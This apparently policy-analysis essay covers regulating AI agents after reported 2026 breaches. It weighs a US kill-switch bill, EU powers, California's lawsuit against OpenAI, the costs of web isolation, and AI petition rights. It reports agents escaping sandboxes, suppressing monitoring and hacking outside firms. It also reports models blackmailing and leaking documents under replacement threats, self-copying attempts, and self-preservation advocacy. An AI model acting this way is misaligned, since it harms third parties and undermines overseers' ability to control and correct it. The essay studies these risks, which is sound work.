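The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding a "covered incident". The secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Such incidents would include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage would also count. Each order would have to be proportionate, so officials would normally try a narrower limit before a shutdown.

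The developer would then have to act as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors could check. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), fines would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The duty to keep the weights is sensible because it preserves evidence about what went wrong and allows the model to be restarted.

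An order would probably have come too late in July. OpenAI's staff connected the attack with their own agents only on 20 July, a week after it had ended, and a department cannot stop a run that the developer has not noticed. In September the agent ran for less than three hours after it got out. A secretary who first had to establish the facts and consult two other officials would have struggled to act in time.

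The duty to build the controls might have done more good. In July, OpenAI needed more than a week to find and shut down the last version of its research model. A company required to prove to inspectors that it could stop every copy would have had a strong reason to learn beforehand where the copies were running.

The bill, however, would apply only to a system whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and only if the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. On a strict reading, this leaves out a model that only the company's own staff use, such as the July research model. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue test for any model that can reach the internet.

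Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to misuse the bill than to solve an emergency with it. He also expects companies to do only the minimum the government requires, "as opposed to competing on safety". The companies' record in 2026 weakens his second point, because they were free to compete on safety before July and several of their barriers still failed.

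His worry about misuse is harder to dismiss. One trigger is a model pursuing a goal its developer never intended, and The Straits Times' *AI 'kill switch' Bill floated by US House lawmakers* summarises a "loss-of-control scenario" as any risky action that the developer did not intend. Models do something like this every week, so a secretary who wanted to punish a company for its politics could usually find an incident to cite.

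### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 93 of the EU's existing AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026.

The Commission would normally begin by gathering information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand documents, and Article 92 lets it test a model, with help from independent experts and access to the source code if necessary. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can ask the developer for measures to reduce that risk. Before doing so, it may hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. A developer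 that refuses a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

The talks could produce something much like graduated access. A developer might promise that its agents will read the live web but will not post to it until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its monitoring. Once the Commission made that promise binding, the developer could not drop it when a competitor released a faster product.

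But these powers apply to products on the market, and the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale. The Commission could therefore withdraw a commercial agent across the EU, but it would have little power over an unreleased model in a Californian data centre, even if that model broke into a European company's servers. Two of the three public powers, like the clearest power of OpenAI's committee, depend on commercial release, although an agent can do damage long before then.

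### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit targets testing itself. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both OpenAI's business and the Foundation as defendants. California is therefore suing the parent body of the committee whose oversight it had secured a year earlier. Bonta bases the case on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. The case does not rest on the 2025 undertakings.

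He alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing models it knew to be dangerous. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the test environment was flawed and nobody supervised it properly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his statement and notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

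IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties. The reported remedies include neither a court-appointed monitor nor specific limits on agents' internet access. No court has ruled on the allegations, and a judge could still include a monitor or access limits in an injunction or a settlement.

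The penalties alone would not change OpenAI's behaviour if the court counted violations by incident. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 incidents would cost the two OpenAI defendants a total of $400,000. Defying an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act for one day could cost 50 times as much. The court might instead count every customer who saw a misleading statement, which would make the penalties far larger. An injunction would probably matter more than the penalties, whichever way the court counted them.

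Legal compulsion has already led OpenAI to disclose more in the investigation. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had described only a handful of incidents in detail. According to IBTimes UK, the 80 cases were self-reported and are not confirmed cyberattacks.

State oversight also has limits, because a state can force a company into court but, like a board committee, still learns about most incidents from the company. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency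 From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states has also demanded more openness.

If Bonta wins on the misleading statements, voluntary promises might become easier to enforce. A company that signed the White House accord and then ignored its auditor could face the same kind of claim. But lawyers would then advise companies to promise less, or more vaguely.

Other plaintiffs want a court to go much further. A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and asked the court to suspend further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav.

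### Speed, independence and legitimacy

The case for leaving decisions with the developer's staff is that they can end a job in 35 seconds and know the systems well enough to tell which workloads share a service. But their employer earns money from capable models, and their managers decide on their careers. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that staff can sometimes win against commercial pressure. It is less clear how often they lose, because a company has no reason to announce the warnings it ignored.

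A company can have mixed motives even for a genuine pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity. A company short of computing capacity may be glad of a reason to postpone a training run. The pause is just as safe, but it is poor evidence of what the company would do if pausing hurt its business.

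A board committee or a trust has more distance from these pressures. Its usual failure is capture, in which supervisors gradually adopt the outlook of the company they supervise. This can happen without corruption, because the company briefs them and answers their questions, and they meet its leaders far more often than they meet anyone an agent has harmed. Fixed terms, a budget the company cannot cut, and a right to hire testers would help, as would letting someone outside the company appoint some of the members. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would be obvious candidates to make these appointments, since OpenAI has already made commitments to them about its committee.

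Neither staff nor trustees can claim to speak for the public. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, nor did the Philadelphia police agree to take part in Anthropic's. People who bear a risk have a fair claim to some say in it, and they usually get it through elected governments. A government can also bind all competitors at once by law, so that a careful company would not have to stop alone. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause joined by rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but that the companies may find it difficult to agree.

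Public authorities are slow, though. California sued 126 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and a judgment could take years. Authorities also have financial interests. California has attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that the money does not control the state's decisions, but an official asked to shut down a model would feel more pressure to protect that revenue.

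These weaknesses are easier to tolerate if the rules on overruling differ for narrowing and widening an agent's access. Staff, the committee and a public authority should each be able to narrow access without the others' consent, because a mistaken restriction usually loses some days of work. An emergency order from the government should lapse after perhaps two weeks unless a court extends it, which would make a political vendetta harder to sustain. Widening access should require the committee's approval, and the chief executive should not be able to approve it instead.

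A developer that thinks the committee has refused unreasonably could appeal to a court or regulator, which would check whether the committee had followed its own published conditions. The government should not be able to widen access by order. Officials may want an agent online as badly as any company, for instance to break into a foreign network, and they could keep the reason secret.

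## What isolation costs and when wider access is worth the risk

Whoever makes the final decision about an agent's access has to weigh the value of a live connection against the damage it might do. Developers have published a little about the burden that monitoring and isolation place on them, and outside researchers have measured how much web search improves a model's answers, but estimates of the size and likelihood of the damage are mostly guesswork.

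### What monitoring and isolation cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce output, though it says the figure varies substantially between workloads. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead means the models can do about 83% of the work they could do unmonitored (1 ÷ 1.2). The percentage overhead is smaller for training as a whole, because the estimate leaves out the computation that updates the model's weights.

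An isolated agent still needs monitoring, though. In September, OpenAI's monitors caught an agent that had no permission to go online. Most of the monitoring cost therefore applies to both isolation and supervised access. Live access probably needs somewhat more monitoring, since harmful traffic is harder to tell from ordinary browsing.

The main burdens of isolation so far have been engineering work and delay. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company used its two-week training pause to improve isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. The September pause lasted another 11 days, bringing the total to 25 days in under three months, although the two pauses did not cover the same work.

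Testing the barrier was probably cheaper. The agents that OpenAI set to attack its own research systems used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million. Outsiders also benefited from the testing, because OpenAI contributed security fixes to the Linux kernel and to several open-source tools that isolate programs from one another.

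Anthropic's losses included staff time. It reassigned teams, and each had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Much of this came from tightening isolation in a hurry, and a developer that built it in from the start would presumably face less disruption. Complete physical disconnection would be a permanent burden. Steven Adler doubts that it would be worthwhile, but in UNN's quotation he is talking about a company that does it alone. If a law required it of every developer, none would fall behind its rivals as a result, but research would still slow down everywhere.

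### How a stored copy of the web works

To build a stored copy, engineers save many pages and index their contents. The agent's searches go to that index instead of a public search engine, and its browser loads results from the saved files. The agent may see much the same page as a person would, but the site's owner never receives a request.

A saved page cannot log anyone in or take an order, so for these tasks engineers have to build a working imitation, such as a shop with invented stock whose server also sits behind the barrier. The agent can fill in the order form and receive a confirmation without sending anything outside the barrier. OpenAI uses both saved pages and working imitations, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

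Browser tasks divide fairly naturally into reading and writing. *Web Bench*, the Product Hunt launch page for a collection of 5,750 such tasks, counts finding and fetching information as reading. Writing includes entering data, logging in and passing two-factor security checks. The table shows roughly how much of each a stored copy can support.

| Task | What a stored copy supports | What needs a live connection |
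|---|---|---|
| Research on settled facts | All of it, if the store holds the right pages | Checking whether anything has changed |
| Research on recent events | Background reading | Anything newer than the copy |
| Learning to use websites | Practice on saved pages and imitations | Coping with real sites that change or block software |
| Buying or booking | Rehearsal in an imitation shop | Current prices and the purchase itself |
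| Correspondence | Practice with simulated people | A reply from a real person |
| Cyber testing | Attacks on a practice network | Seeing how the model behaves among real systems |

Several of the tasks that need a live connection also involve acting on other people's computers, so when a committee grants access for them, the same permission increases both the benefit and the danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much an offline copy of the web can do, though their positions are fairly close. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI considers the internet unnecessary for training and for most testing. The French engineering publication Techniques de l'Ingénieur reports that Anthropic thinks complex web research is hard to simulate faithfully offline, and that isolating training infrastructure would be delicate and costly. OpenAI's position leaves room for exceptions, such as the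 complex tasks that worry Anthropic, and Anthropic has cut live internet access for its own internal tests despite its doubts.

A bad copy can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's September agent began looking for a way out when its search tool returned unrelated results, and an Anthropic research model submitted a real government form after losing its practice version. Part of the money spent on making the copy more complete therefore counts as safety spending.

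Moving tests offline also makes models harder to compare. Public benchmarks for web search use the live internet by default, as Search Engine Journal notes, and Anthropic has dropped some of them. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some firms were discussing in August whether to run cyber tests on the live internet. Technology firms had kept such work in sandboxes for a generation. The attraction is better evidence about what models do in the real world. But when the UK AI Security Institute ran a test of this kind, models took forbidden actions in about 8% of runs.

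Permanent isolation would remove most of the usefulness of an agent such as OpenAI's Dots, which browses the web and runs applications for its users. This is a common objection to isolation. But OpenAI's rule covers training, and the company can give a model live access later, for internal use, so isolation for a few months only delays that access.

### What web access adds to performance

The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes the best available measurements, made by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. The researchers used BrowseComp, a set of questions that should require an agent to combine facts from several web pages.

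One experiment removed all search and browsing tools from eleven models. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions from memory, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62% of a Chinese version. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how much internet access contributed.

In another test, the researchers left the search tool in place but removed every page that supported the right answers. All the models they tested this way scored lower than they had with no tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5% to 2.3% on the English questions. The models apparently gave up correct answers when the search failed to confirm them.

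This suggests that a stored copy of the web with the wrong gaps could be worse than no web at all. The experiment was harsher than ordinary use, since an archive would not normally lack exactly the pages a question depends on. Telling the model how old the copy is, and that a missing page proves nothing, might help.

The same researchers also wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the previous 90 days, such as an earthquake or a newly registered software flaw. A copy older than that cannot answer them, but a live connection does not guarantee an answer either. The Decoder reports that search performance drops sharply once models have to go beyond what they already know, and that when agents found supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time. A committee should ask for a measured gain on the actual task before it accepts that an agent needs the live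 web.

These experiments compare finished models with and without search. They don't show whether a model trained on a stored copy of the web is worse than one trained on the live internet. UNN notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the new approach will work.

Some valuable work needs no internet connection. The model in the speedrun found its new training method inside a sandbox. An AI can also prove theorems, repair code and analyse supplied data offline. Access to earlier papers would usually help, but stored copies can provide that. Isolating an agent that does only this sort of work preserves most of the benefit.

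### A rule for comparing the options

A committee can put these considerations into one calculation for each option:

net value = benefit − (chance of a breach × loss that a timely stop would not prevent)

The net value of wider access is *B* − *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, where *B* is the benefit, *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* is the full loss and *s* is the share of that loss that a timely stop averts.

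The figures in this example are invented and cover one month, in thousands of dollars. Supervised access yields a benefit of 100 after running costs, isolation yields 20 and shutdown yields nothing. The chance of a breach is 2% under supervised access and zero under the other two options. A breach would cause a loss of *L*, but a timely stop averts half of it. The net value of supervised access is 100 − 0.02 × 0.5 × *L*, or 100 − 0.01*L*.

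| Full loss from a breach | Supervised access | Isolation | Shutdown | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 20 | 0 | Supervised access |
| 8,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Supervised access and isolation tie |
| 9,000 | 10 | 20 | 0 | Isolation |
| 10,000 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Isolation |
| 12,000 | −20 | 20 | 0 | Isolation |

Supervised access is better than isolation only if the full loss is below 8,000, and better than shutdown if the loss is below 10,000. If the loss is 9,000, a developer could truthfully tell its committee that supervised access is better than switching the agent off. The committee should still refuse access, because isolation is worth twice as much, which a comparison with shutdown alone leaves out.

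If a faster stop averted three-quarters of the loss instead of half, supervised access would beat isolation up to a loss of 16,000. Halving the chance of a breach would have the same effect, so a developer can choose whichever improvement is easier. After the September incident, the faster stop was probably easier, because the stop had been slow even though the alert came quickly. Blocking software of the kind Anthropic now uses can do better still against actions it recognises, since it acts before they run.

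### When nobody knows the probability

The 2% chance of a breach is the least reliable number in the example. If the true chance is somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, the loss at which isolation becomes better could be anywhere from 32,000 (at 0.5%) to 3,200 (at 5%). With a range that wide, it may be impossible to choose between the options using the rule.

If the committee is fairly sure that a breach would cost 9,000, supervised access beats isolation when the monthly chance of a breach is below about 1.8% (80 ÷ 4,500). The members then need to judge only whether the chance is below that figure.

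Even this is hard to show from experience. If the chance of a breach were 1.8% a month, an agent would have to run for about 167 months, or almost 14 years, before a record with no breaches became less than 5% likely. Twenty agents could supply the same number of months in under nine, but only if their failures were independent, and copies of one model behind one barrier would probably fail together. A sound system and a deceptive one waiting to act could also produce the same clean record, so the committee would have to rely mainly on direct attacks on the barrier and drills of the stop.

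The assumption that isolation has zero chance of a breach is just as doubtful. OpenAI's September agent had only a stored copy of the web and reached the internet anyway. If isolation has a 0.5% chance of a breach, with the same loss and the same allowance for stopping it, its value at a loss of 9,000 falls from 20 to −2.5. Supervised access, at 10, is then the best of the three options. With these figures, isolation is never the best option, because supervised access is best for losses below 10,000 and shutdown is best above that.

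That result depends on a stop working equally well in both cases. It should work better under isolation, where a breach is easier to recognise. If a stop averted 90% of the loss from an isolated agent, isolation would be worth 15.5 at a loss of 9,000 and would again be the better choice. So a developer gets the full value of isolation only if it can also stop a run quickly, which OpenAI failed to do in September.

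### Losses nobody can reverse

Stopping the system doesn't reduce a loss that is complete before anyone can act, or one that continues after the stop. If the system has copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, *s* is effectively zero. In the example, supervised access would then be better than isolation only if the loss were below 4,000.

If the chance of a breach is 2% a month, the first breach comes on average in about the fiftieth month. By then supervised access has earned 80 a month more than isolation, or 4,000, which is where that figure comes from. A repairable loss may be worth risking on those terms because the work can continue and earn the money back, but after an irreversible loss there may be no more months in which to earn anything.

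The rule fails when the loss has no sensible upper limit. Any chance of that loss then outweighs any benefit, so the calculation rules out supervised access, but it also rules out isolation if there is the slightest chance of a leak. Putting a very large number on the loss doesn't help much, since the answer would depend on which number someone chose.

A committee would do better to deal with such losses before doing any arithmetic. Whatever the expected benefit, it could refuse live access to any system that testers cannot show to be unable to keep itself running outside its developer's computers, and apply the rule only to systems that pass. This takes judgment too, because no test proves incapacity completely, but the committee would be arguing about a particular ability that testers can investigate.

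### When one group gains and another pays

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the developer gets most of the gain, and much of the loss may fall on others, such as Hugging Face's staff or the Philadelphia police.

Suppose the developer expects to pay only a tenth of the damage. Supervised access in the example is then worth 100 − 0.001*L* to the developer, which will prefer it to isolation for losses up to 80,000. For everyone together, the limit is still 8,000. Making the developer liable for the whole loss would close the gap, as long as the developer had the money to pay. Liability works less well for harm that money doesn't repair, such as a delayed murder inquiry.

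Restrictions also harm organizations outside the developer. OpenAI accepts that limiting Astra's cyber capabilities will stop some agencies and businesses from using the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A hospital that stays vulnerable for this reason is worse off, even if no OpenAI agent ever touches its systems. The committee should count that harm, but a developer has a reason to exaggerate it, so the evidence ought to come from the hospitals.

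Access may be unfair even when the total is correct. If an agent makes its developer 100 richer and exposes a stranger to an expected loss of 50, the rule allows it, but the stranger may reasonably object that nobody asked them. A committee can partly address this by limiting the agent to sites whose owners have agreed to take part, which would lower the benefit somewhat and remove most of the complaint.

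### When it pays to wait

The rule compares options for one month and leaves out anything the committee might learn later, so it can undervalue waiting.

Suppose the full loss is 7,000 and the committee thinks a monthly breach chance of 1% is as likely as one of 3%. At the average of 2%, supervised access is worth 30 a month and isolation 20, so the rule favours access now. But access is worth 65 if the chance is really 1% and −5 if it is 3%. A committee that first found out which was true would choose access at 1% and isolation at 3%, for an average of 42.5 a month.

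If the tests took three months, waiting in isolation would forfeit 30 in benefit. The better decision afterwards would be worth an extra 12.5 a month, which would make up for the delay in less than three more months. At a loss of 9,000, waiting has no downside because isolation is already the better choice.

This works only if someone runs the tests and they can distinguish the two cases. Isolation by itself produces little evidence about how an agent behaves online, so a committee that requires complete evidence before allowing any access might wait forever. OpenAI found faults in its long-running model during limited use by its own staff, after earlier tests had missed them. It argues that such lessons can strengthen tests and safeguards "before access expands".

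A small grant of access can be the better way to learn about the agent. In the earlier case where the full loss is 9,000, the committee could let the agent read 20 listed sites, with no credentials and no money. The benefit would be only 40, but if the limits keep the worst loss to 1,000, the net value is 30 (40 − 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000), compared with 20 for isolation and 10 for full supervised access. The keepers would also see how the agent handles live pages, which they could not learn from stored copies.

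## Whether a right to petition makes a system safer

Better barriers make a breach less likely, and supporters of a right to petition hope it would also give a system less reason to attempt one. Suppose an agent learns that staff will replace it later that day. With no way to appeal, it can only accept the decision or resist. If a panel will hear its case, resisting could hurt its chances of a favorable decision, so an agent that expects a fair hearing may prefer to wait.

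The claim that a right to petition makes a system safer is about behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings or legal standing. It does assume that the system chooses actions by their likely results and believes its petition will get a real hearing.

### A game in which both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the most developed version of the argument. It treats people and a misaligned AI as two players in a game. The AI is a future system that might escape human control but might not win a fight. Each side can attack the other or ignore it, with these payoffs in arbitrary units.

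| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Whatever people do, the AI gets more by attacking. If they attack, it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, and if they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. People face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

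Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than having to defend. They concede that other games might fit, including some in which mutual attack is not inevitable. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They also define an attack by people broadly enough to include shutdown, retraining and total control. By that definition, OpenAI attacked its long-running model by retraining it after the GitHub post. The law allows this because the company owns the model, and the authorities would support the company if the model resisted. Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it any further, because it already expects to be switched off.

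### Why contracts might work better than a ban on shutdown

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be switched off without good reason would be a fragile remedy. In their example, people still exploit the AI but must treat it better, which moves 1,500 of their 5,000 to the AI. The AI now gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. People keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

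Sharing prevents an attack only if the total exceeds 4,000. The AI needs more than 1,000, or it will attack. People need more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since people could gain by breaking it, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger later.

The paper instead proposes letting AI systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully damage them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading continues until somebody attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so trading depends on each side expecting the other to trade. The paper opposes giving AI systems a right to copy themselves,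 improve themselves or keep their activities private, because each of these rights would probably make people less safe.

The result depends heavily on how long the trading lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if each trade carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently ending the trading, all the trades together are worth 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from an attack. With these payoffs, trading is worth more than attacking only if that chance is below 0.06%, although larger trades would raise the limit. Anthropic retired eight models in the first eleven months of 2026, so a model would have good reason to expect its trading to end soon.

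### Whether a hearing would be enough

A right to petition offers a system much less than a contract does, because the panel can refuse, but it is also much safer to grant. Under a contract, an AI could earn computing power "to be used as the AI wished", which an access committee should not give to a system it distrusts.

The same game gives a rough estimate of the chance of success a hearing would have to offer. Suppose people plan to shut the system down but hear its petition first, and a successful petition is worth 3,000 to it. If a refusal is worth nothing, petitioning is better for the system than attacking only if it expects a greater than one-in-three chance of success. No responsible panel could promise that, because it would be granting requests to keep the system from attacking.

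Suppose that a refused system goes into storage, with its weights kept and a chance to ask again, and that it values this at 800. It then needs only about a 9% chance of winning its petition (200 ÷ 2,200) to prefer petitioning to attacking. If it valued storage at more than 1,000, it would have no reason to attack even if it were sure its petition would fail. These values are invented, and nobody knows how a real model would rank storage. But the calculation suggests that a promise to keep the weights could do more for safety than the hearing.

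Strong barriers also help. If they cut the value of an attack from 1,000 to 100, a system that gets nothing from a refusal needs only about a 3% chance of winning its petition for petitioning to be worth more than attacking. A right to petition is therefore more useful alongside good security than as a replacement for it.

Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are too weak for this to matter yet, because people can reliably switch them off. They seem to overestimate that reliability, given how long OpenAI took in July to find every running version of its research model. Still, no known model has had a realistic chance of winning a conflict with people over shutdown. For now, tests of how models behave are better evidence than bargaining theory about whether petitions make a system safer.

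### Models threatened with replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known tests. Researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, they gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails showed that Kyle, the new technology chief, would replace the model that day with a system that had the opposite goal, and that he was having an affair.

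Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals and left only the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 almost never did. When they removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

The researchers had deliberately removed the honest alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the board could not be reached. In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 considered writing to Kyle to suggest a discussion, but judged that this was unlikely to succeed and would take too long. Such a message would have been close to a petition, but the model had no reason to think anyone would hear it.

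A hearing about shutdown would not have helped in another scenario, where the researchers guaranteed that the model would not be shut down or restricted but had the company abandon the model's goal. Every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival, with rates ranging from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to every run for three others.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reports that later Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 onwards, get perfect scores on these tests. But training can improve a score without fixing the underlying problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations like the test. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set,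 in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

Training on scenarios like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. According to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude Why*, the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Lawfare concludes more broadly from the original experiments that models under pressure, with access, a goal and a way to act, sometimes did things their institution would not have authorised. A petition procedure would give such models another option, but it would not remove the harmful ones.

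### A test of an escalation channel

In 2025 Francesca Gomez tested something close to a petition in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, which borrows methods that companies use to keep trusted employees from turning against them. She added an externally controlled escalation channel to Anthropic's blackmail scenario, which guaranteed a pause and an independent review. She tested 10 models over a total of 66,600 runs. Without any safeguard, the models blackmailed someone in 38.73% of runs on average. The channel reduced the rate to 1.21%, and adding an email bulletin about compliance reduced it further to 0.85%.

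The channel cut blackmail by about 97%. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, a cut of about 61%. The experiments used different sets of models, so the comparison is only approximate.

Gomez also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used the affair to put pressure on people even when nobody threatened the model or had goals that conflicted with its own. The channel stopped this too. But Gemini used the channel 19 percentage points more often when the affair involved the technology chief rather than the chief executive, and Grok-4 used it 7 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 used it 26 points less often. Gomez could not tell whether the models were reporting a risk in good faith or trying to threaten someone through the channel.

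Gomez's result is encouraging, but the scenario favoured the channel because Anthropic had left the model no other honest way out. Many deployed agents can already ask their user for help, so a new channel might make less difference to them. The scenario also ends with the model's response, so the result doesn't show what a model would do after a reviewer rejected its petition.

These tests do not measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Before Claude Opus 4 acted, Anthropic asked it to decide whether it was in a test. It committed blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choice, but the gap suggests that tests can understate misbehaviour as well as exaggerate it. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a simulation.

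*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews several of these experiments, including one on OpenAI's o1. When o1 had a strong goal and found messages about its replacement, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the new system in about 2% of tests. The review treats this as a sign that o1 may be capable of such behaviour, not that it normally acts this way.

The real breaches of 2026 suggest that agents could also use a channel to report tasks that can't be done as set. According to the companies, the agents were mostly trying to finish a task, not to avoid shutdown. Some had no permitted way to finish, and one had first tried to abandon its task. A simple reporting system would take less work than a hearing and might prevent more harm, as long as staff responded to the reports.

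### A petition as a means of persuasion

The main argument against petitions is that they let a system make its case to the people who control its access. A system that can't get through the barrier may be able to persuade the panel to open it.

Models can learn to argue for their own survival without breaking any rule. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports on models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. Researchers tested them in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and a separate model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One model, playing a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, scored 8 for clear advocacy without refusal or deception. Some training examples removed any personal stake but still recommended keeping the system on operational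 grounds. A panel could receive that argument from a model protecting itself or from one giving honest advice, and it could not tell which from the text alone.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics and were paid to research them. The table shows the average shift in percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated.

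| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p.

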